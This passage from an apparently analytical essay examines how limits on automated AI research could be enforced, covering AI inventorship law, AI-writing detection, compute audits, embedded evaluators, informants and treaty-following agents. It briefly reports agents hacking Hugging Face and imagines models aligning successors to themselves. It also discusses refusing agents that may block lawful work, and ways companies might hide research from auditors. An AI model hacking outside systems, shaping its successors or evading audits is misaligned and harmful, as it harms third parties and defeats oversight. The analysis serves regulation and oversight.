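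No regulator has yet had to enforce such a rule on AI research. But patent offices have had to decide whether a machine can be an inventor, and many journals and conferences ask authors what AI contributed to their papers.

### Who counts as an inventor

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied for US patents on two inventions and named his AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) refused the applications. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, upheld the refusal because the Patent Act requires an inventor to be a human being. The court did not decide whether people can patent what they invent with AI's help.

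The USPTO addressed that question in its February 2024 guidance, which Squire Patton Boggs' *New Inventorship Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) summarizes. To qualify as an inventor, a person had to contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or making it work. The contribution also had to be significant compared with the whole invention, and explaining what was already known didn't count. Merely recognizing the value of an AI system's output did not necessarily make someone an inventor.

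In November 2025, the USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) withdrew this approach. Courts had developed the test to decide which of several people were joint inventors, and the office reasoned that it made no sense to apply it to one person working with a machine. Examiners now ask whether the person conceived the invention, which means having a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention" in mind. A general goal or a research plan is not enough. The guidance compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and treats them as tools even though they may "generate ideas". Examiners must reject applications that list an AI system as an inventor, but the office generally presumes that the people an applicant names are the true inventors.

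It is unclear how the guidance applies when the tool supplies the main idea. The researcher in the example had only a goal before she read the agent's suggestion and a complete idea afterwards, so she could be said either to have conceived the method or to have learned it from the agent. Rich and Borella (2025) argue that the law has not changed, since both versions of the guidance rest on the same court decisions, but that the office now wants examiners to be more flexible and more willing to grant patents.

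Courts elsewhere also require a human inventor, but some require little from that person. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in June 2024 that a person must have influenced the invention, though the influence need not be inventive or substantial, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *AI cannot be named as inventor*. The Swiss Federal Administrative Court's *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025) describes the inventor as someone who contributes to the AI process and recognizes the invention. A researcher who set an agent to work and saw that its result was useful would probably qualify. Thaler also lost in Japan, where the Supreme Court dismissed his appeal in March 2026, according to SOFTIC, a Japanese centre for software law. An appeal board of the European Patent Office requires applicants to name a "legally capable person", but AI-generated inventions remain patentable,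 according to Just Patent Law's *T 0528/25* (2026).

Copying these standards into a ban would be a mistake, because a lenient test of human contribution, which gives applicants more patents, would let more AI research through. The German court took the view that every AI-generated invention involves some human contribution. By that standard, almost every experiment at an AI company would count as human work, because somebody there started the agent.

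### What a human-only rule encourages

A rule that only people can be inventors gives a company a reason to find a person to name. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) advises companies to document human contributions and to avoid naming AI systems in application materials. This is sensible advice for honest applicants, but it may leave an examiner with little sign of what the AI system did.

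Falsely naming a person as the inventor becomes riskier when the patent owner sues someone for copying the invention. The law firm Nixon Peabody expects defendants to argue that no human conceived it, according to SunMedia (2026), a Taiwanese outlet that summarized the firm's alert. The USPTO's guidance does not bind judges, and a court could invalidate the patent if records show that AI conceived the invention. The firm infers from the recent case *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties* that a single claim without a human inventor could invalidate the whole patent, including the claims that people did conceive.

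Nixon Peabody therefore wants inventors to keep their prompts. If an inventor supplied genetic data from patients with a particular cancer and asked for genes that meet stated conditions, the prompt suggests that the AI system was following a person's plan. A request to find every possible treatment in a body of cancer data does not suggest this, so the inventor would need to show creative selection or testing afterwards. Buyers may want such evidence too. Atamewan (2026), in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, argues that uncertainty about who made an invention is a distinct risk that should lower the price a buyer pays.

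These pressures would be much weaker under a ban on automated AI research. AI companies keep many of their training methods secret, and competitors can't challenge the authorship of a method they have never seen. Nixon Peabody itself suggests considering secrecy when an invention has no clear human inventor. A patent owner also has a reason to keep prompts, since they may be needed to defend the patent, but a company under a ban might be safer without them. A ban would have to require companies to keep their prompts and penalize those that did not.

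### Studies of AI-assisted writing

Scientific publishing gives some idea of how often people use AI without saying so. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) studied more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. Use of certain style words, such as "delves", rose suddenly after chatbots became popular. From the size of the increase, the researchers concluded that authors had used AI on at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024, and on as many as 40% in some groups of papers.

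Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, turned this minimum into an estimate. They examined the full text of about 1.19 million papers for 379 marker words. For each word, they extended the trend from 2018 to 2022 to predict how many papers would contain it if nobody used AI. For example, the trend implied that 33% of abstracts would contain the word "these" in December 2025, but 50% did. Even if every AI-edited abstract contained the word, the share of edited abstracts would have to be at least

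(0.50 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33) ≈ 25%

If only some edited abstracts contained the word, the true share would be higher. Holzwarth and colleagues repeated the calculation for large sets of words, counting papers with at least one word from the set, and took the highest reliable result as the minimum share. Nearly every edited paper contains at least one word from a large enough set, so this minimum should be close to the true share. In simulations, the method came within two percentage points of the true share.

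By one estimate, 89% of papers showed signs of AI-assisted writing by December 2025. The estimate assumes that earlier trends in word use would have continued without AI. People may have picked up chatbots' vocabulary, which would make the estimate too high, or started to avoid it, which would make it too low. The method also gives only totals. A paper that contains "delves" may have been written entirely by a person, so counting marker words can't show that a particular researcher lied.

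AI-written text does not prove that AI produced the research. In passages of equal length, Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI in 68% of discussion sections but only 32% of methods sections. In 2025, 37% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries had such signs, compared with 72% of papers from elsewhere. We would expect this pattern if many scientists use AI mainly to improve their English. AI-produced research can equally go undetected, because a researcher can describe an agent's experiment in her own words and leave no trace of the agent in the text.

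### What authors disclose

Most leading journals require authors to disclose AI use, but few papers contain a disclosure. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) found that about 70% of 5,114 journals had an AI policy, nearly always one that required disclosure. Of the 75,172 papers it searched that were published since 2023, 76 (about 0.1%) disclosed AI help with writing. AI-generated text increased at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy.

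Some of the other authors had probably complied, since He and Bu searched the methods and acknowledgements sections and a few journals instead collect disclosures through the submission system or a cover letter. The researchers' method estimates the amount of AI text in groups of papers but can't identify which papers contain it, or separate language polishing from writing whole passages. The disclosure rate had risen to 0.43% by early 2025, still tiny compared with the amount of AI text.

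For its 2026 meeting, ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, required authors to disclose any use of a language model in their papers. A human author had to be accountable for the research even if a model produced all of it. This is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but it means readers can't tell from the author list whether a person or a model did the work.

Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, examined 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR and found AI disclosures in 64%. At EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology, 40% of accepted papers had one. Nobody knows how many authors used AI without disclosing it, so these figures aren't compliance rates. Of the ICLR disclosures, 96.5% mentioned editing the paper and only 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data. Mohapatra and Pruthi also asked 109 computer scientists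 what authors should disclose. Respondents rated synthetic data the most important item and editing one of the least important. They also considered disclosure more necessary when the AI system had done most of the work.

The same disclosure appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions, stating that the language model had played no part in the ideas, methods or experimental design. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that the papers had no authors in common, and a detection program classed the statement as AI-generated. The statement may be true of some of the papers, but it is poor evidence about any of them. A company that had to certify human authorship thousands of times a year might well use a standard paragraph too.

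ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* for its 2027 meeting requires authors to disclose AI's help with proposing hypotheses, designing experiments, implementing methods and interpreting results. It only recommends disclosure for brainstorming, suggesting experimental parameters and editing code. These lists are more useful than a general duty to disclose, but they overlap when an agent proposes a hypothesis during brainstorming or implements a method by editing code.

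NeurIPS, another large conference, asked authors in 2025 to describe their use of language models if it was an important, original or non-standard part of their method. Such a rule requires less disclosure as a practice spreads. If every laboratory uses agents to run experiments, an author could call them standard and leave them out.

Authors may also expect disclosure to hurt them. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) argues that readers who learn only that a researcher used AI may think less of the work before they can judge how she checked it. Under a ban, admitting AI use could also lead to a fine or a prison sentence, so disclosure would probably be less reliable than it is in publishing.

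### Catching individual authors

Conference organizers have recently tried to identify individuals who break their rules on AI use. In 2026, a section of NeurIPS for position papers, which argue for a point of view, required people to write the papers themselves and use AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. According to NeurIPS (2026), the chairs ran 969 submissions through Pangram, a program that estimates whether passages are AI-generated. They rejected 178 and asked the writers of another 123 for evidence of their own work. Of the rejected papers, 22 came from authors who had denied using AI or had not declared it.

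The chairs first tested Pangram on passages from ten papers that predated ChatGPT. It flagged passages that AI had written from a one-sentence plan, but not the originals after permissible AI editing. This is encouraging, though the sample was very small. The chairs acknowledge that authors who use AI extensively but responsibly are often indistinguishable from those who break the rules.

Yet the policy allowed AI in the research behind the papers. A paper's text would have passed if a person had written it, even if an agent had developed the whole argument, while the chairs could have rejected a paper that AI had written up from a person's argument. A regulator interested in who did the research would want the opposite result.

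The machine learning conference ICML used a different method to catch individual reviewers who broke its rules on AI use. According to a news report reposted by Library Learning Space (2026), organizers sent reviewers papers with hidden instructions that prompted language models to include telltale phrases in their reviews. They rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because an author had broken the rules when reviewing. Such phrases are much stronger evidence than writing style, but the organizers could obtain them only because they controlled the document that reviewers would give to the AI system, and an inspector of AI research rarely has such control.

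### Records of who did the work

A company's own records should reveal more than its published papers. Agent logs are probably the best records, because they show what a person asked for and what the agent produced. If the researcher asked only for a better training method and the agent proposed the order of the problems, her claim to the idea looks weak. But she might already have had the idea and asked an open question to see whether the agent would agree. The log can also overstate her part if she pasted in a detailed plan that another model had written.

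The NeurIPS chairs asked for version histories. Authors had to mark a version from before they used AI, one from just after the AI's largest edits, and the final paper, and show that AI had added no new substance. This works fairly well for text that someone wrote over several weeks, but less well for code, because an agent may save its changes under the account of the engineer who started it. A version history also shows only when an idea entered a file, which may be long after a person or an agent thought of it.

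Inventors have traditionally kept laboratory notebooks, with dated pages that a colleague signed as a witness. American courts look for such evidence because they don't rely on an inventor's word alone. A witnessed page is good evidence that the researcher understood an idea by a certain date, but an agent could have suggested the idea to her that morning, and an agent can also draft the notes.

An interviewer could ask the researcher why she chose the experiment, what she expected and which alternatives she rejected. Someone who only signed the report would struggle to answer, unless she had studied it beforehand. An honest researcher can also mistake an agent's suggestion for a new idea of her own, an error psychologists call cryptomnesia. Someone who talks to agents all day has many opportunities to make it. A colleague who saw the work might correct her account, if he was willing to talk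 to an inspector.

Output per researcher is harder for one person to distort. A team of ten has about 400 working hours in a week. If it reports 4,000 experiments, people can have spent an average of only six minutes on each:

400 × 60 ÷ 4,000 = 6 minutes

It would then be hard to believe that they had designed every experiment individually. But an engineer with an ordinary program could set up 1,000 runs in an afternoon by varying a few settings, and researchers did this long before agents existed. Like the studies of marker words, the calculation can raise doubts about the total without identifying any false entry. A company could also lower the figure by crediting the work to more people.

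Records made before a result is known are more convincing than explanations given afterwards. A regulator could require researchers to register a hypothesis and its origin before a large experiment, then compare a sample of entries with the researchers' AI prompts. This would expose careless false claims, but registration would be too slow for experiments that take ten minutes.

### When nobody knows whose idea it was

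Sometimes the question of who produced a result has no true answer, whatever the records show. A researcher might ask an agent why training on hard problems keeps failing. The agent lists six possible causes. She thinks the fourth is wrong but notices that it would make sense if the order of the problems mattered. The agent suggests three orders, she combines two of them, and the agent corrects a mistake in her version, which gives them a method that neither would have reached alone.

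A ban on AI-run research has to distinguish AI's work from people's, which patent law can avoid doing by treating the agent as a tool. If the ban required a researcher to state whose idea the method was, she would have to guess, and her employer would prefer that she credit a person. Requiring her to state the AI's contribution as a percentage would be no better, since nobody has a way to measure it.

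The rule could instead depend on things an inspector can observe. It might require a named person, whether or not she thought of the experiment, to explain its purpose before it starts, review the result and have the power to stop the next one. This suits a law meant to preserve human oversight, because a person can supervise an experiment she didn't devise. It does less to slow research, since a competent researcher could learn to explain an agent's plan much faster than she could devise one.

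The NeurIPS chairs placed the burden of proof on the authors whose papers they suspected. An AI regulator could similarly presume that agents had done a company's research unless the company showed otherwise. A large company could automate its record-keeping, but a scientist who works on paper or talks through ideas with colleagues might be unable to prove that she did the work herself.

### Rules that ignore authorship

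Many supporters of limits would avoid these disputes by regulating compute or the research itself. For example, Dean and Larsen's compute accounting and Anthropic's waiting period apply no matter who gets the credit. To enforce a waiting period, an auditor only has to establish that researchers used the new model, which is easier than deciding how much it contributed.

This is a good reply, and it makes false attribution the easiest of the four routes to close. But a compute cap doesn't improve supervision of the agents, so a legislature worried about losing oversight would still have to specify what people must know and do.

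Human researchers would bear much of the burden of rules that ignore authorship. Under a compute cap, a person's experiment counts against the allowance just as an agent's does. If agents make more progress per hour of chip time, managers will tend to give them the compute, so a cap meant to slow automated research could lead a company to automate more of its remaining research. A ban on the research itself would also restrict students and academics who pose little danger.

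Lawmakers could exempt such people's unaided research, but if the exemption also covered companies, those companies would again have a reason to misstate who did the work. Exempting any developer whose total compute stays below a small limit would protect most of these people without requiring anyone to determine who had the idea. It would not help people at the largest companies who want to keep doing their own research.

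## What auditors, compute records and informants could detect: estimates and models

Enforcing even a rule that ignores who had an idea requires finding out what a company's chips were doing. A frontier company runs too many jobs for an inspector to read each one. No company has been subject to a binding compute cap, so the evidence on detection consists of proposals, estimates and some calculations.

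### From job records to a published figure

The most developed scheme is verified compute allocation disclosure, in which a company reports what it used its compute for and an independent auditor checks the report. Dean and Larsen describe it in four steps.

The company logs every job, with the account that started it, the type of chip, the time and the number of chip-hours. A research entry also lists the code, the data and the links between jobs and agents. An entry for a customer's use of a model also records the amount of text and whether the company later trains on it. It includes the conversation too, unless the customer's contract forbids the company to store anything. An auditor could not read those customers' requests, which is a weakness if one of them is doing research for the company.

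In the second step, the company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as Nvidia H100 hours. AI classifiers and staff then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle because chips were broken, held in reserve or newly installed. An inflated estimate of idle compute could hide research, and so could a conversion ratio that undervalued the chips used for it. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their conversion ratios.

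The third step is a public report, perhaps every two weeks. It gives the allocation, the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects from outside capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to appear. If 5% of the compute labelled as non-capabilities research were really capabilities work, the chance that the sample included at least one mislabelled project would be

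1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

Readers might still not recognize it from the company's own description, and a project that used very little compute would hardly ever appear.

Dean and Larsen want the report to go through a channel that punishes false statements. They would start with the safety framework that frontier developers publish under California's SB 53, then move to financial disclosures or direct regulation. They expect chief executives and boards to check the figures carefully if they could be caught lying. These checks would help against staff who hide work from their managers, but much less if the managers ordered them to hide it.

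The fourth step is the auditor's verification, which Lifland divides into two checks. The auditor confirms that the company used the compute the auditor can see as it claims, and that there is no other compute. An experiment on rented chips in a non-party state could escape the second check because it might never appear in the log. An auditor could look through contracts and payments for signs of such missing experiments.

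David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that tools to directly verify what a data centre is computing are not ready to use. He thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would let the data centres reopen.

### What a 6% error would mean

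Dean and Larsen find that basic logging is not enough to verify a slowdown, because a company facing a real limit would be under much more pressure to cheat. They estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. They do not say in their summary of the estimate what the 6% is a percentage of, and the possible meanings differ a lot.

Suppose a company reports that it spends exactly 15% of its compute on capabilities work, the maximum under a 15% cap. If the error is 6% of the reported capabilities work, the true share could be 15.9%, which hardly matters. If it is 6% of the company's total compute, the true share could be

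15% + 6% = 21%

which is 40% more than the law allows. A regulator should plan for the second case until someone shows that the first is correct. Under a 5% cap, the same six-point error would let a company do more than twice the permitted work.

For a company with a million H100s, six points are 60,000 chips. At half their rated speed, over a year, these would perform

60,000 × 0.5 × 10¹⁵ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

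This is enough for nine training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. A regulator who had to be certain that capabilities work stayed within the 15% limit could cap reported capabilities work at 9%, but an honest company would then lose two fifths of its allowance.

If a company's reports were each off by about six points in a random direction, the average over a year's 26 reports would be off by only 6 ÷ √26 ≈ 1.2 points. But if the company always classed the same kind of research as customer service, every report would be wrong in the same direction, and averaging would not help. Auditors would therefore do better to look for one persistent bias than to check every small discrepancy.

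### A million agent sessions a day

Companies already rely on AI to sort their records, and an auditor would have to do the same. An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose a company's agents complete a million sessions a day, of which 0.5%, or 5,000, are prohibited research. A classifier catches 95% of the prohibited sessions and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

- true alarms: 0.95 × 5,000 = 4,750
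- false alarms: 0.02 × 995,000 = 19,900

The classifier misses only 250 prohibited sessions, but about four in five of its alarms are false because lawful sessions outnumber prohibited ones by 199 to 1. If a person spent ten minutes on each alarm, the company would need more than 500 full-time reviewers.

AI could also review the alarms, though this is expensive and leaves some doubt about the findings. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long, and 1.2 million file fragments. METR used AI agents for much of the reading, but its investigators were still unsure whether they could trust those agents' reports. The AI reading cost roughly $400,000, or about $300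 per transcript. At that price, reviewing the alarms in the example would cost more than $7 million a day. The real daily cost would be much lower, because ordinary sessions are shorter and METR also had to analyse the file fragments.

To enforce a cap, an auditor needs a good estimate of the total and doesn't have to identify every prohibited session. If a is the share of sessions flagged, f the false alarm rate and d the detection rate, then

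prohibited share = (a − f) ÷ (d − f) = (2.465% − 2%) ÷ (95% − 2%) = 0.5%

This works only if the auditor knows the false alarm rate very precisely. If the rate were 2.5% and the auditor believed it was 2%, the estimate would be about 1%, twice the true figure. The auditor would have to check a large random sample by hand to measure the rate, and repeat the check whenever the work changed. The company would also have to convert sessions into compute, because one session might use thousands of times as much as another.

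Grouping sessions by project would make the alarms far more useful. If a lead agent started 200 sessions of openly prohibited research, the classifier would flag about 190 of them. It would flag about four in a lawful project of the same size, so an auditor could easily tell the two apart. But the 95% detection rate applies only if each session looks prohibited when read alone. In a project divided into data cleaning, software maintenance and fault repair, each session resembles lawful work, and the classifier might flag these sessions no more often than lawful ones. An auditor would then have to read the lead agent's plan, if there was one.

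### Research that leaves little trace in compute records

Some of the most valuable research would hardly appear in the totals. Barnett (2025), *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 pretraining improvements used in two prominent open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the operations in the original publication's experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware.

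Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations. Many of these were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers could test them without training a model. Some still needed many chips for a short time. For example, ZeRO, which introduced a method for training one model across many chips, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

Even a major invention could be cheap. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A single H100 at half speed could repeat them in

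4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (0.5 × 10¹⁵) = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

At a company with a million such chips, that is about a millionth of one day's compute. An estimate with a 6% error would miss it, and so would a random sample weighted by compute.

Barnett also found that capping operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of the improvements, as would a limit of eight H100s. MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Barnett, who works at MIRI, concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that lawmakers should combine them with other measures, such as legal restrictions. He also doubts that chip export controls would slow such progress in rival states, which probably have enough hardware already. Experiments in states outside the treaty would therefore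 be especially hard to prevent by limiting chips.

The study probably understates how much compute the improvements took, because publications often leave out failed attempts and later, larger tests. Barnett also had no data on the secret methods of closed models or on reinforcement learning. But most of these researchers had little reason to save compute, and under a cap they would run smaller experiments and stop sooner. The count treats every improvement as equally important, so losing half of them could mean losing much more or much less than half of the progress.

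Experiments are also getting larger. Among improvements that took more than negligible compute, the number of operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). If the trends continued to 2028, the typical improvement would take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. That would be easy to notice at a university or a small foreign laboratory, but it would be only 0.1% of the chips at a company with a million.

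Comparing the company's current training method with last year's could still reveal such improvements, though only after the research was over.

### People who know what the work was for

Auditors can learn what compute is being used for more easily from people than from records of chip-hours. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supports Amodei's proposal to place embedded evaluators in every frontier company, with roughly an employee's access. Amodei would have them check whether the company's safety practices are adequate and work as described. The AI Futures Project would give auditors similar access so they could confirm that compute booked to customers served customers.

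An embedded evaluator who attends planning meetings could learn that a change to the program that selects practice problems is meant for the next training run. She could also ask an engineer to explain an experiment credited to him. Embedded evaluators are therefore the best of the proposed checks on task splitting, ordinary optimization and false credit. They would see much less of what a contractor did in another country unless they could also see its records, and they would struggle to detect a plan that existed only in agents' files. Leicht warns that if AI systems build their successors quickly, even embedded evaluators may find it hard to tell whether development is proceeding safely.

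Access also doesn't guarantee that outsiders will learn what an evaluator found. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. A law would need to let evaluators tell the regulator everything relevant, even if the public saw less.

#### Interviews and monitoring under the draft treaty

*Article IX* of MIRI's draft treaty would provide for checks on researchers as well as companies. Each government would have an agency that explained the restrictions to researchers in neighbouring fields, punished violations and ran a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries. The treaty's own agency, ISIA, could interview people who have worked on restricted topics or who work in adjacent areas, and monitor their employment and whereabouts. It could also place auditors in high-risk organizations.

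Tracking people suits a field with few experts. The article's notes cite a 2025 estimate by David Luan, head of Amazon's laboratory for advanced AI, that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge compute budget to develop a frontier model. If several of them moved to the same non-party state, ISIA would have a good reason to ask what they were doing. But Scher counts about ten times as many technical staff at the top companies, and a researcher can direct agents abroad without leaving home. Monitoring would also become less useful as agents needed less expert direction.

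The system for reporting accidental discoveries is better suited to honest uncertainty. If unrelated changes added up to a better training method between March and July, engineers who noticed could report it. However, the article includes no protection from punishment for people who come forward, so they might keep quiet. An explicit amnesty for prompt reports would fix this. The harm to liberty is harder to reduce, since a government would be following people who had broken no law and might only work on statistics.

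#### Informants

The AI Futures Project thinks that, if penalties were harsh, interviewing whistleblowers and protecting them by law might be enough to verify how a company uses its compute. It still considers auditors with extensive access a better option.

Informants are most useful against deliberate evasion. An engineer may know that her manager told the team to record research as customer service, that a colleague signed an agent's report without reading it, or that the useful results came from a laboratory overseas. Logs would not contain this if the people involved avoided writing it down.

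Automation reduces the number of people who could inform. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has an independent 5% chance of reporting it within a year. With 20 such people, the chance that somebody reports it is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If each person on a secret project independently had a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so is 64% with 20 people and 14% with three. The 5% is invented, and people who share an office don't decide independently, but a project run by agents and a few managers would clearly be easier to keep secret than one that needed 20 engineers. Informants also have nothing to report if everyone on the project sincerely believes the work is legal.

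#### Agents designed to refuse

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that generally follow instructions but refuse any that would breach a particular treaty. Governments could then make commitments about their agents' behaviour without letting foreign inspectors see everything the agents do. The article gives uncontrollably rapid automated AI research as one example of what a treaty might forbid. However, the proposal covers only agents deployed by governments, and private companies do most frontier research.

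If companies had to use such agents, a lead agent asked to design a better training method might refuse before any task reached another agent, which would prevent the work and leave a record. An agent asked only to repair a failed run, or to speed up a routine for later use, could not tell what the work was for unless it also saw the wider project. The company could also switch to another model, perhaps an open-weight one without the restriction, so an auditor would still need to know which models the company was running.

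Refusals would also stop some lawful work, because an agent would have to interpret "capabilities research" thousands of times a day, and judges and experts disagree about much simpler rules. The article says that technical, legal and political problems still have to be solved. It also discusses special bodies that could settle questions of interpretation. These would help with disputed cases but would be too slow to rule on every task.

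| Check | Task splitting | Ordinary optimization by general agents | Experiments in non-parties | Crediting people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute records | Link jobs that one agent started. Miss changes that accumulate without a plan. | Can show where code ran. Barely register cheap improvements. | Cover only the chips a company must report. | Show that agents ran the job, whoever signed the result. |
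| Embedded evaluators | Good when staff discuss the plan. | Good, since they can ask about the code's use. | Poor without access to foreign partners. | Good, though a prepared researcher can be convincing. |
| *Article IX* interviews and monitoring | Some help if people planned the project. | Little, since the engineers may do only lawful work. | Can reveal researchers who move. Miss remote work. | Some help, if interviewers know the field. |
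| Informants | Good for deliberate schemes, poor when agents hold the plan. | Little, if colleagues see nothing wrong. | Good when staff at home know of the arrangement. | Good when colleagues saw the work. |
| Treaty-following agents | A lead agent may refuse. One with a single task may not recognize the project. | Little, since the use comes later. | None where companies use unrestricted models. | May stop the work. Don't expose a false signature. |

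### How much time a cap could gain, and how much evasion would cost

Imperfect detection is acceptable if a rule still delays dangerous systems long enough to justify its drawbacks. Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would gain roughly a year. They don't think a year would be enough to prevent disaster, and would use the time to put a more lasting policy in place.

A simple calculation gives an idea of what a six-point error would do to that year. Let s be the true percentage of compute spent on capabilities work. In Dean and Larsen's example, it is 66% without a cap. If the speed of research varies with compute to the power k, the extra time needed to reach a given level of ability is proportional to

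(66 ÷ s)^k − 1

With k = 1, research slows in proportion to compute. With k = 0.5, compute and labour matter equally, and the cap doesn't reduce labour. If the true share is 21% when it should be 15%, 63% of the delay remains with k = 1 and 70% with k = 0.5. A one-year delay would shrink to between seven and a half and eight and a half months, which is a serious loss but preserves most of the benefit.

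The calculation assumes that evasion means using extra compute. It leaves out ideas like those Barnett studied, which take little compute to develop and would let a company get more from the compute it was allowed. His results don't contradict the estimated delay, because he asked which improvements researchers could have found at all under a compute limit. A company with less compute could still find them, but it would test fewer ideas each month.

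*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a different model, in which algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments and the growth of AI time horizons is proportional to the growth of compute. Halving the growth of compute would therefore lengthen the doubling time of time horizons from METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months to 7.2. The model applies better to a rule that slows chip purchases than to a sudden cut in the share of compute used for research. It also excludes the possibility that supporters of a cap fear most, that AI could keep accelerating its own progress through better software alone.

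### The delay from waiting periods

Lifland reports the AI Futures Project's estimates for two milestones. The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, would match the best people at AI research and fully automate the field. The second, a later system called Top-Expert-Dominating AI, could automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
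|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In this model, the longer period starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in an AI system, an assumption that Lifland calls generous. Amodei's proposal would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so companies might use many intermediate versions immediately. The 14-day estimate also assumes that the rule stays in force throughout the rapid rise in capabilities. Lifland stresses that the figures for the longer period are medians from wide distributions, so the true delay could be very different.

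In these estimates, each day of waiting delays the first milestone by roughly one day and the second by nearly two. A company that secretly began using a new model on day 30 of a 60-day waiting period would therefore erase about half of the delay. This would be easiest to detect if the company ran thousands of coding agents, because they would use a lot of compute and the model's name would appear in the log. A few conversations with the model about how to train its successor would be much harder to detect and might give the company some of the model's best ideas.

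Slowing AI progress for long requires slowing research. Lifland estimates that postponing one pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continued, would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. He thinks the estimate is slightly too low. Even so, it suggests that an auditor who watched only large training runs would miss the research that matters more to the pace of progress.

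Compute caps and deployment delays fail in different ways, which is an argument for having both. The forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates caps as about as good as delays or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. A cap slows research immediately, while a delay has more effect over the long term. Under a combined rule, a company that found ways to do more within its cap would still have to use older models. elifland and romeo see so little difference between the two that they would support whichever was politically easier.

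Time is valuable mainly if people use it to make AI safer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who can take compute for safety research either from customers or from capabilities research. If full-speed development had a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, taking compute from customers and using more of it early would lower the chance to 51%; a 25% chance would fall to 14%. Both results were within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research.

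On those assumptions, a regulator could get most of the benefit without detecting capabilities research. But the result applies to one assumed limit on how much service customers may lose, and nobody knows how much a given amount of compute improves safety. Gan also finds that committing compute before anyone knows which safety methods will work has little downside unless the safety research also advances capabilities. Much safety research does, so an auditor would still need to know what the safety compute produced.

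### Rules based on risk

Amodei would rather have the government block the training or use of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, also favours blocking a company's internal use of risky models, mostly as part of a system of risk assessments, over moving its compute elsewhere. IFP likewise wants resources to move only after a company crosses a risk threshold. These critics object that a cap slows harmless and dangerous research alike.

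The AI Futures Project accepts much of this argument and considers a well-run limit on risk ideal. If a company caught its models trying to align their successors to themselves, slowing research would probably help, but withdrawing those models until the problem was fixed would help more. A limit on risk would also reward companies for using a safer design that needed ten times as much compute. In principle, it would make relabelling pointless, because the assessor would have to judge the danger whatever the company called the work.

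The group's example shows how uncertain the judgement would be. It imagines three companies that may each create a 1% risk of catastrophe a month. If all three used the full allowance, the total risk would reach

1 − 0.97¹⁷ ≈ 40%

after 17 months. The American aviation regulator, by comparison, allows a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. Assessors would have to tell a 1% monthly risk from a 3% one without ever having observed the event, and the companies would press them for the lower figure.

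Assessors would also need much of the same evidence as the auditors of a cap. Lifland argues that a company could ignore almost any safety requirement when using compute that nobody was monitoring, so both approaches need a complete account of the chips. He and Westover would cap research compute now. Westover thinks rules based on safety assessments are currently the wrong way to slow development. A cap also gives officials less discretion. The AI Futures Project notes that a compute limit would apply equally to all frontier companies, whereas a government could use a subjective risk assessment to punish a company it disliked.
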